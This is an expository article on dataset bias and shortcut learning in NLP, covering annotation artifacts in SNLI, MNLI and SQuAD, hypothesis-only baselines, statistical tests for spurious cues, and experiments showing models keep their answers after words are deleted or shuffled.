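# Out-of-distribution failure and adversarial brittleness in NLP models trained on biased datasets

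## What a biased dataset is, and what it means to fail outside it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains every word of that hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses these pairs to show how a model could answer NLI questions without working out who did what to whom. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis gets the first pair right and the second wrong.

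A surface cue is a feature of the text, such as the presence of the word "not", that predicts the label in a dataset but is not what the task is meant to test. Dataset bias is a correlation between a surface cue and a label that comes from how people collected the data. (Bias here has its statistical sense, as distinct from social bias, which is prejudice against groups of people.) A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a surface cue. A language-understanding model with a shortcut can score well on test data from the same source as its training data, then fail on text where the cue is absent or occurs with a different label.

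### Four tasks and three datasets

An NLI model usually chooses among three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it could be true or false given the premise. Entailment is looser here than in logic, requiring only that a person who reads the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true.

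Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. "The dog chased the cat" is a paraphrase of "The cat was chased by the dog" but not of "The cat chased the dog". In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question and must mark the part of the passage that answers the question. If the passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", the answer is "gravity".

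In fact checking, or fact verification, the model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither. The sentence "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" supports the claim that the Danube reaches a sea, refutes the claim that it flows into the Baltic, and gives no information about its length. Du, He and colleagues discuss one dataset for this task, FEVER, in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. In all four tasks the model has to relate two texts, which is one reason word overlap, the share of words in one text that also occur in the other, comes up so often as a cue.

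Much of the evidence concerns models trained on three datasets. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) because the main hand-labelled collections of the time were far too small for neural networks. Nearly all the premises were captions from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. They showed each caption, without its photo, to a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The worker wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo (the entailed hypothesis), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradictory). About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the official,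 or gold, label.

Photo captions describe visible scenes, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or obligation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which was built by the same procedure from different premises. It has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of American English, including government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. A group of 387 workers wrote the hypotheses, again one for each label. The training data and the "matched" test data come from five of the genres, and the "mismatched" test data come from the other five.

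Both corpora are still used with large language models (LLMs), generative models that usually receive a task in a prompt without being trained on the dataset. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, takes its test items from SNLI's development set and MNLI's validation set.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the question-answering dataset, SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), from paragraphs in 536 Wikipedia articles. They asked crowd workers to write up to five questions on each paragraph, spending about four minutes per paragraph, and to highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. The researchers evidently foresaw that workers might copy their questions from the passage, because they asked for fresh wording, repeated the request above every paragraph and disabled copy and paste.

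### Why writing to order leaves regularities behind

For each caption, an SNLI worker writes one sentence that must be true, one that might be true, and one that contradicts the caption. The worker can write the first by leaving out a detail or replacing a specific word with a general one, and the second by inventing a motive. There are many ways to write the third, but adding "not" takes almost no thought. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives a set of examples that uses all of these shortcuts. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis mentions only "at least three people", the neutral one has the woman selling sticks "to help provide for her family", and in the contradiction she is "not taking money".

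The instructions may prompt some of these habits. SNLI workers were shown the three hypotheses about dogs in a field quoted earlier as examples, and these already contain a general word ("animals"), a mention of the setting ("outdoors") and a purpose clause ("to catch a stick"). In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examine this explanation in 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. In one, QUOREF, several of the designers' sample questions start with "What is the name", and so do many of the questions that workers then wrote.

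Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, give a more general account based on psychology. They start from the mental shortcuts people use to save effort and work out how each would show up in someone writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. A worker who settles for the first acceptable idea will spend little time and write little. The correct answer is freshest in the worker's mind, so the worker may list it first, and may take it from the first or last sentence of the passage. Workers are also likely to reuse a phrasing that worked once. Malaviya and colleagues recorded working time and keystrokes to look for these signs, whereas Gururangan and colleagues had only the finished sentences to reason from.

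A dataset also takes on the personal habits of its writers when a few people write most of it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) therefore proposes that different people should write the training and test examples.

Bias in a dataset doesn't make any single example wrong. The woman who is not taking money does contradict the premise. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem is the distribution, which leans towards certain kinds of entailment, neutrality and contradiction. A predictive word can also be legitimate evidence. A dog is an animal, so a model that infers "animal" from "dog" is doing what the task asks. The problem arises when the model answers "entailment" because the hypothesis contains "animal", regardless of the premise.

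### Why a random test split cannot expose a shortcut

A model of this kind is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training shows it examples with their labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. Standard training minimises the average loss over the n training examples,

L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f the model and ℓ the loss on one example. Nothing in the formula refers to the reason for an answer. (Why training so often settles on the cue when a better rule is available is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

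Most models in the studies from 2018 to 2020 were trained in two stages. In pretraining, a network such as BERT or RoBERTa learns from a large body of unlabelled text, chiefly by predicting hidden words. In fine-tuning, researchers train the network further on one labelled dataset, such as MNLI, to produce a fine-tuned encoder. Throughout this second stage, the network is exposed to whatever regularities the labelled dataset has.

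To check whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its examples, researchers test it on data held back from training, usually chosen at random. This catches memorisation but not shortcuts, because a random split gives both parts the same regularities. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 pairs in a collection have "not" in the hypothesis, and 8,000 of those are contradictions. A random tenth of the collection will hold about 1,000 pairs with "not", about 800 of them contradictions. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" will therefore be right on about 80% of such pairs in the test part, just as in training.

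If any two rules give different answers on a share d of the pairs in a dataset, their expected scores on a random test split differ by at most d. So if word matching and real understanding disagree on only 2% of pairs, the expected score of a model that matches words will be within two percentage points of that of a model that understands the text. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons in which each shape always appears in the same corners and the moons are smaller. A model can sort the pictures by shape, by position or by counting white pixels. As long as the test pictures follow the same pattern, it is impossible to tell from the score which rule the model is using.

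As a precaution, no premise appears in more than one split of SNLI or MNLI, so models are not tested on premises they were trained on. But the hypotheses in every split come from the same procedure, and the cues that Gururangan and colleagues describe are in the hypotheses.

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source, by the same procedure, as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if the source or procedure differs. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, write the OOD condition as P_train ≠ P_test, meaning that the training and test examples come from different probability distributions. This condition is broad, and they report that the field has no standard definition of an OOD example. For example, MNLI's mismatched test data count as OOD because their premises come from genres that are not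 in the training data. But workers wrote the hypotheses under the same kind of instructions as in training, so a cue in the hypothesis that predicted the label in training may still predict it.

The distinction is even harder to apply to LLMs because their developers often do not disclose the pretraining text, so others cannot be sure what lies outside it. As workarounds, Yang and colleagues mention artificial examples and real data from after the model's training cutoff.

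### Three ways to fail

A model may do worse on data from a different source than its training data. For example, researchers may train it on SNLI and test it on MNLI, or train it on text about technology and test it on text about biology. These tests use ordinary examples collected for other purposes, so they are close to real use. But vocabulary, topic, sentence length and labelling habits all change at once, so the score alone gives little idea of the cause.

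A model may also fail on a controlled test set, which is built so that a specific shortcut gives the wrong answer on a known part of the examples. The judge and actor example is a small test of this kind. McCoy and colleagues built a large one, HANS, and models with high MNLI scores did very badly on the examples where word matching gives the wrong answer. A model that relies entirely on word matching should get every item right where matching works and every item wrong where it does not. The drawback is that such sentences are artificial and may be rare in ordinary text.

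An adversarial example is an input that someone has written or altered to make a model err, while the right answer stays clear to people. If someone adds the sentence "The mayor's signal causes the confetti to fall" to the passage on precipitation, a person will still answer the question about precipitation with "gravity", but a model that looks for the sentence most like the question may answer "the mayor's signal". Because the attacker searches for failures, the error rate on such inputs measures how easily someone can find an error, not how often errors occur in normal use.

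Usage varies, and Yang and colleagues count human-written adversarial data as another source of OOD data. Adversarial and OOD data are still worth distinguishing, because the same drop in accuracy means something different in each setting.

### What else could explain a drop

Suppose a model scores 90% on its own test set and 60% on a new one. A shortcut would explain the difference, but so would several other things.

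The model may lack a skill that the new items require. Some older NLI models ignore word order, so they treat the two sentences about the judge and the actor as identical, and no training data could teach them the difference. A model can also lack knowledge of particular words. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model trained only on examples where "believed" takes a noun as its object has little basis for rejecting the entailment. McCoy and colleagues thought it arguably unfair to test a model on a construction absent from its training data, so they chose verbs that appear there in the relevant constructions.

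A model may also score lower on new items because they are harder. MNLI premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI, and cover far more subjects, so a model could lose accuracy when moved from SNLI to MNLI even if it relied on no spurious cue. Testing people on the same items is a useful but imperfect check, because items that are hard for a model may not be hard for a person.

Some of the labels may be wrong or follow a different convention. When Bowman and colleagues had SNLI pairs relabelled, the majority disagreed with the original writer in 6.8% of cases, and a further 2% had no majority label. Rajpurkar and colleagues classed 6.1% of 192 SQuAD questions as ambiguous because they disagreed with the crowdworker's answer or saw no unique answer. If a new test set has more such items than the old one, every model will score lower on it, even one that understands the text perfectly.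 "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if annotators assume both sentences describe the same boat, and is neutral if they don't. A model that has learned one convention will lose points on a test set that uses the other.

If a model relies on a shortcut, we can predict which items it will get wrong, which wrong answer it will give, and that it will do well on similar items where the cue points to the right answer. Errors that fit this pattern are much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in the average score. They do not show why the model behaves this way, however, because a model that cannot represent word order will produce the same pattern as one that could but never needed to. McCoy and colleagues allow for both causes, the model's design and too little signal in the training data.

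Word counts and tests on partial inputs show that a cue exists and how much it can raise a model's score. Controlled tests, adversarial examples and data from other sources show how a trained model behaves when the cue no longer helps. Experiments that change the training data or objective and repeat the tests come closest to showing that the bias caused the failure.

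## Cues that can be read off the dataset

The simplest way to test whether hypotheses reveal their labels is to train a classifier on them without their premises. Counting words then helps identify the cues behind the classifier's score.

### Hiding the premise

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, divide the method into four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, in this case the hypothesis.
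2. Cut every example in the training and test sets down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training set.
4. Test it on the shortened test set.

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot do the task, because the same hypothesis can have any of the three labels depending on the premise. For example, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption about dogs in a field but follows from one about two pet dogs on a sofa.

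The score to beat is the majority baseline, the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common label. The best expected score that any hypothesis-only classifier could reach is

A* = E_h [ max_y P(y | h) ],

the average, over hypotheses h, of the probability of the likeliest label y given h. If hypotheses carry no information about labels, P(y | h) is the same for every h, and A* equals the majority baseline. So a classifier that clearly beats the baseline proves that there is a cue. One that fails to beat it proves much less, because it may simply fall short of A*.

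Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched data and 52.3% on the mismatched data, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. The table gives its accuracy on the test data, or on the development data for MNLI.

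| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote one for each label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MNLI (matched) | Crowd workers wrote one for each label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers, reworded as statements | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | A program generated likely inferences | 57.3% | 62.6% |
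| FN+ | A program replaced one word of the premise | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| ADD-1 | The premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Rules rewrote existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | The premise with a noun in place of a pronoun | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The gain is largest on SNLI, but it is slightly larger on SPR, whose hypotheses come from templates, than on MNLI, whose hypotheses were written by crowd workers. Crowd workers writing hypotheses to fit a given label therefore cannot be the only source of cues. SPR hypotheses ascribe a property to something, as in "Experts were sentient" (true) or "The campaign was sentient" (false). A classifier can get these right by learning that experts are people and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias because the regularity also holds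 outside the dataset.

On FN+, the classifier apparently learned to detect bad grammar. The program that built the dataset swapped in supposed paraphrases, and the bad ones often left ungrammatical sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations". When Poliak and colleagues read a sample of the hypotheses, 88% of those the classifier had correctly labelled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled not entailed.

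Hypothesis cues can also survive translation. *AmericasNLI* (2021) builds on SNLI and MNLI to test models in languages with very little training data. Its best hypothesis-only model reached 44.23% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels.

The method works for any task with more than one input. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on five question-answering datasets with either the question or the passage missing. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories with questions, a model that never saw the question answered more than half the items correctly. This is weaker evidence on tasks with only yes-or-no answers, where random guessing would get about half right. In CBT, which gives a 20-sentence story before each question, models did about as well with only the last sentence.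 Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD to be better constructed.

### The writer as a cue

Some cues come from the person who wrote the example. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* tests for these with BERT on MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Adding the writer's ID to each example raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI and from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA also rose, from 53.6% to 55.3%, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

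Models do not normally receive such a code, so the next experiment tested whether BERT could identify the writer from the text. For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, it reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. (F1 combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with the share of its guesses for that writer that are right, and a perfect score is 1.) On MNLI, which has many more examples and writers, the scores stayed below 0.5.

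Finally, the researchers trained BERT on some writers and tested it on others. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower on all five groups of unseen writers than on random splits of the same size, by as much as 23 percentage points. To check whether the new writers' questions were simply harder, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of an individual writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which a difference in difficulty would not explain. On MNLI it hardly changed, so the differences between MNLI's writers are probably in difficulty.

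### Which words and lengths go with which label

A hypothesis-only score shows how much information there is in the hypotheses, but not where it lies. To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a label c occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] = log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ].

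PMI is zero if the label is as common among examples with the word as it is in the whole dataset, and positive if it is more common.

For entailment, the top words were general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", along with vague quantities such as "some" and "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they were modifiers ("tall", "sad", "popular"), superlatives and "because", which add details that the premise leaves open. For contradiction, they were negations ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing"), "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

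Poliak and colleagues computed p(c | w), the probability of label c given that the hypothesis contains word w. In SNLI, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the 108 hypotheses with "sleeping" were contradictions. In MPE, where the hypothesis-only classifier gained nothing, the most predictive words were much weaker cues. For example, 51% of the 88 hypotheses with "sitting" were contradictions.

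Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifier must draw on many cues to reach 67% accuracy. One of them is the length of the hypothesis. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, whereas 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. The differences are smaller in MNLI.

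### How much evidence a word count gives

PMI measures the strength of an association but not the amount of evidence for it. Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels and a word occurs with one of them 45% of the time. Its PMI with that label is log(0.45 / 0.333) ≈ 0.30, whether it occurs 100 times or 1,000. A word that occurs only once gets log 3 ≈ 1.10, the highest possible value. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count to pull the values for rare words towards zero, but the choice of 100 has no theoretical basis.

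Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test statistic instead:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p0 is the share expected if the word carries no information about the label (1/3 for SNLI). The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the ratio of the observed deviation to that size. For the word with p̂ = 45%, z is 0.117 / 0.047 ≈ 2.5 at n = 100 and 0.117 / 0.0149 ≈ 7.8 at n = 1,000.

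A z of 2.5 would be notable for one word chosen in advance, but SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and well over a hundred of them would reach 2.5 for a given label by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level, 0.01, by the size of the vocabulary, which puts the threshold near z = 5. The invented word would need about 400 occurrences to reach that threshold, so it fails at 100 and passes at 1,000.

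Many ordinary words in SNLI pass this test. "For" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. These words are only slightly associated with their labels, so a PMI ranking places them far below "nobody", but they are so common that chance cannot explain the association. A weak cue can therefore have a high z, and a word with 10,000 occurrences passes if just 36% of them have the same label. Estimating how much a cue could help a model also requires the size of the association and the frequency of the word.

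Collecting more data by the same procedure does not remove a cue. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a biased writer, for a task with two labels. The writer thinks of examples without bias, but when a certain word turns up with the "wrong" label, the writer discards the example with probability r and thinks of another. Of the examples with the word, the proportion that have the favoured label is then

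1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.2 this is about 56%, whatever the size of the dataset. But z grows with the square root of n, from about 1.1 at 100 occurrences to about 11 at 10,000. Larger datasets should therefore contain more cues that can be detected, and Gardner and colleagues found many fewer in a random quarter of SNLI than in the whole dataset.

### Should any single word predict the label?

The test treats every departure from p0 as a fault in the data. Gardner and colleagues defend this by arguing that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry any information about the label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. For example, most film reviews that contain the word "amazing" are positive, but the word can also appear in a sarcastic review or after "not", so a competent reader would check the context. On this view, the meaning of a sentence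 comes from how its words combine, and a model that uses the correlation has learned how people tend to write reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that such a model is useful for sorting reviews, but their concern is with tests of understanding.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this gives every correlation the same status. In a set of film reviews, for example, both "amazing" and the name of a popular director might go with positive labels. Changing "amazing" to "awful" will often change the opinion the review expresses, while changing the director's name will not. In Eisenstein's causal account, a label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if it would stay the same when the feature changed. Correlations with such features are the most troubling, because correlations without a causal basis often fail to carry over to other kinds of text.

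A cue can meet either standard without meeting the other. The director's name is informative although the label doesn't depend on it. If half the reviews with "not" say "not bad" and half say "not good", the word predicts nothing by itself and gets a z of zero, but removing it would reverse the sentiment of every one of those reviews.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many features in language tasks meet neither standard. Negation in NLI is an example. Adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis usually produces a contradiction, so a good model must respond to the word, but it must not answer "contradiction" every time the word appears. It is unrealistic to expect negation to be uninformative in natural text, and a model should not be required to ignore it.

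Eisenstein's objection seems right for diagnosing a dataset. A high z identifies a candidate, but someone who knows the task still has to decide whether the correlation comes from how the data was collected. There is evidence that much of the correlation for negation does, since *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. Gardner and colleagues' standard is still useful for building a test set, because a model cannot score well by reading single words if no single word predicts the label.

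### Cues that span both texts

Neither a hypothesis-only classifier nor a count of single words can detect a cue that lies in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. In SNLI, for example, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

Feng and colleagues constructed an extreme case by adding a code word to every premise (A, C or E) and another to every hypothesis (B, D or F), and letting the combination determine the label. A with B means entailment, A with D neutral and A with F contradiction. For C and E, the same three hypothesis codes map to the labels in a different order. Each code occurs equally often with each label, so its z is zero, and a classifier given only the premise or only the hypothesis can learn nothing from the codes. A model given both can get every example right by memorising the nine combinations.

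The real SNLI also contains cues of this kind. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT scored 70.10%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, so with one extra word it solved about 15% of the examples that it could not solve from the hypothesis alone. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". No person would see a contradiction between the two, but people in SNLI captions tend to smile at cameras, and the most similar training examples were contradictions about smiling children.

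A low score from a partial-input classifier therefore doesn't show that a dataset is free of cues. SWAG's designers, for example, selected the wrong answers in their multiple-choice dataset to fool a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers, but BERT, which saw the full input, solved the dataset easily, as Feng and colleagues recount. The score also depends on the classifier. BERT scored three points higher than fastText on SNLI's hypotheses alone.

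### Whether a model uses the cue

A successful partial-input classifier uses cues because it has nothing else to learn from. A model trained on whole examples might ignore them.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether NLI models rely on cues in the hypothesis by dividing each test set into Easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. Three leading models of the time, trained on full premise-hypothesis pairs, scored between 92.4% and 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and between 69.4% and 72.7% on the Hard part. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on these cues. The gap is consistent with this, but Hard examples may be difficult for other reasons. For example, mislabelled pairs are probably overrepresented among them, since a cue that suggests the correct label leads the classifier away from the recorded one.

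Gardner and colleagues used a more direct test, giving trained models a single word, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once the other way round. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI assigned the label a higher probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The model had therefore learned the correlations. It is less certain whether it uses them when given two full sentences, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural.

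*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) works with ordinary sentences and automates every step from finding cues to testing for their use. An LLM reads 5,000 MNLI training pairs in batches, without labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. The code can use both texts in a pair, for instance by checking how many words they share, which a word count cannot do. Another LLM checks that the code matches the pattern's description.

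Statistical filters then remove most of the candidates. The main measure is the odds ratio, the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by its odds when the pattern is absent. If half the pairs with a pattern are contradictions (odds of 1) and a quarter of the other pairs are (odds of 1/3), the odds ratio is 3. Ravuru and Srivastava keep a pattern only if its association with a label is significant in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. They also correct for the number of patterns tested and merge those that overlap. They kept ten cues for MNLI. Three were forms of word overlap associated with entailment, and the others included negation in the hypothesis (contradiction) and hypothesis length (neutral).

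To test whether a model uses a cue, they first look at pairs where the cue is present but points to the wrong label. If the model gives that label more often than it does when the cue is absent, the cue goes on to the main test. GPT-4o edits pairs as lightly as possible so that the cue disappears and the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and a different LLM, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label still holds. For each edited pair they compute

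Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair),

where "label" is the one that goes with the cue. A model that relies on the cue should become less confident in that label. They count the cue as used if the average drop exceeds three percentage points and is statistically significant.

BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, with the same result in three training runs. Three cues for contradiction that affected BERT had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, although both models had the same training data. Neither model used the cue that combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio was 10.01, compared with 2.86 for "never" with contradiction. The strength of a correlation in the data is a poor guide to whether a particular model depends on it.

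The count of nine may be too high. When several cues occur in the same pair, GPT-4o removes them together, so the drop gives only an upper bound on the effect of each. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, BERT appeared to use all ten cues under joint edits but only nine when each edit removed a single cue. Ravuru and Srivastava do not report this stricter test for MNLI. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, six had changed the correct label, and a good model should change its answer in those cases.

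They ran the same procedure on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, to check that it could return a negative result. It found ten cues in each, mostly sentiment words, with average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough examples to test five cues in SST-2 and eight in IMDB, and BERT used none of them. This result comes from one training run of one model. An edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive will usually leave or add other praise, so the test shows only that BERT does not depend on that particular word. BERT may still be adding up positive and negative words instead of reading the review as Gardner and colleagues would want.

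The method can find only cues that fit into a line of code, which excludes most differences of topic or style, but it finds more than a word ranking does. On CivilComments, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, while the method's proposed patterns covered mentions of six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset tracks. A model that treats such mentions as a sign of toxicity has a social bias as well as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for cues in RewardBench2, which records which of several LLM answers people prefer. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. They did not test any models on this data, so it is unknown whether any reward model (a model that scores LLM answers) relies on this cue.

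Researchers now apply the same distinction to LLM judges. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies judges used to locate the error in the record of an AI agent's failed run. The test moves one cue within the record without moving the error, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

### Checking a dataset written by an LLM

New datasets still need these checks, even when a language model writes them. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write NLI pairs about the culture of eight Southeast Asian countries, with instructions meant to prevent the cues known from SNLI and MNLI. The three hypotheses for a premise could differ in length by at most four words, entailed hypotheses could not repeat much of the premise, and contradictions could not rely on "not" or "no". The instructions also banned "might" from neutral hypotheses and words such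 as "all" and "always" from neutral and contradictory ones. In a pilot study, common words were still associated with particular labels, so the researchers banned those words too.

They then kept only pairs that two classifiers got wrong. One was a simple statistical model that used the words of the English version. The other was DeBERTa-v3, a strong fine-tuned encoder that they assumed lacked the cultural knowledge the pairs required. Only 492 of 23,712 candidates (2.07%) passed the first round. GPT-5.2 rewrote the rejected pairs under stricter rules, and three more rounds added 1.23%, 1.28% and 0.82%.

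Two classifiers guessing independently would both be wrong on 4/9 of the pairs, or 44%, so most of the candidates were clearly predictable in some way. But fewer than 98% may have contained a surface cue, because DeBERTa-v3 reads both sentences and may have understood many pairs correctly, with or without the cultural knowledge. And if the word-based model scored the same examples it had learned from, memorisation would account for some of its success.

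The final dataset has a normal part, from the first round, and a hard part made of rewritten pairs. Across 17 models, average F1, weighted by label frequency, fell from 81.89% on the normal part to 70.29% on the hard part in the Southeast Asian languages, and from 84.05% to 70.88% in English. Fine-tuned encoders lost the most, which would make sense if the rewriting had removed cues they depended on. But many of the hard pairs leave the cultural concept unstated, so they require more knowledge.

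Selecting pairs that a good model gets wrong also tends to bring in mislabeled pairs, which makes human review more important. Native speakers reviewed the pairs and changed 8.89% of the labels. Chomphooyod and colleagues report that they then looked for shortcuts based on negation, length and word matching and found none, though this doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

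## Taking words away: how much accuracy survives

A hypothesis-only classifier is given the hypothesis without the premise. Researchers can also keep both texts but delete every word of one class, such as the nouns, or shuffle the words. They then check whether a model still gives the label that was right for the intact pair. If people can no longer work out that label, a model that still gives it is probably relying on something other than the meaning of the two sentences.

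Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) built a test of this kind for MNLI in *NLI Data Sanity Check*. In one of their pairs without nouns, the premise is "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis is "Every single is a". BERT correctly labelled it a contradiction, and a person might too, since "not all" clashes with "every single" whatever the missing nouns were. In another, the premise is "The, or Where the?" and the hypothesis is "The of saving". BERT correctly chose entailment, but it is hard to see how anyone could infer that from the remaining words.

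How often people fail on damaged text is therefore part of the evidence. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021), crowd workers judged 94% of shuffled texts incomprehensible, compared with 8% of intact ones. Other workers labelled NLI pairs damaged in nine ways and got 35% right, compared with 77% for intact pairs. RoBERTa kept its original label for 79% of MNLI pairs after the hypothesis was shuffled. The evidence is weaker for noun removal, because Talman and colleagues relied on examples and did not measure how well people label the pairs.

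### Results from fine-tuned encoders

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of the experiment in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to a model's confidence, for as long as its answer stayed the same. SQuAD questions shrank to 2.3 words on average and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model still gave the correct answer, with more confidence than before. People's F1 score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 with full questions to 31.7 with shortened ones. Because the procedure searches for deletions that leave the model's answer unchanged, it doesn't measure how much accuracy would survive if the words to delete were chosen in advance.

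Removing a whole word class avoids this problem. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.7% to 69.8% when Talman and colleagues removed the nouns from the test pairs, and to 80.7% when they removed them only from the training pairs. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) extended the test in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* to eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tasks. RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2's film reviews fell only from 94.6% to 87.3%, but its score on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, fell from 64 to 18 on a scale where 0 is chance.

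The SST-2 result need not involve a shortcut. A review that calls a film an "unclassifiably awful study" is still clearly negative without the word "study". Models may also infer some of the missing words. When Talman and colleagues removed all the nouns from sentences in a paraphrase dataset, RoBERTa guessed the first missing noun correctly 14.7% of the time. For verbs, it was right 31.1% of the time.

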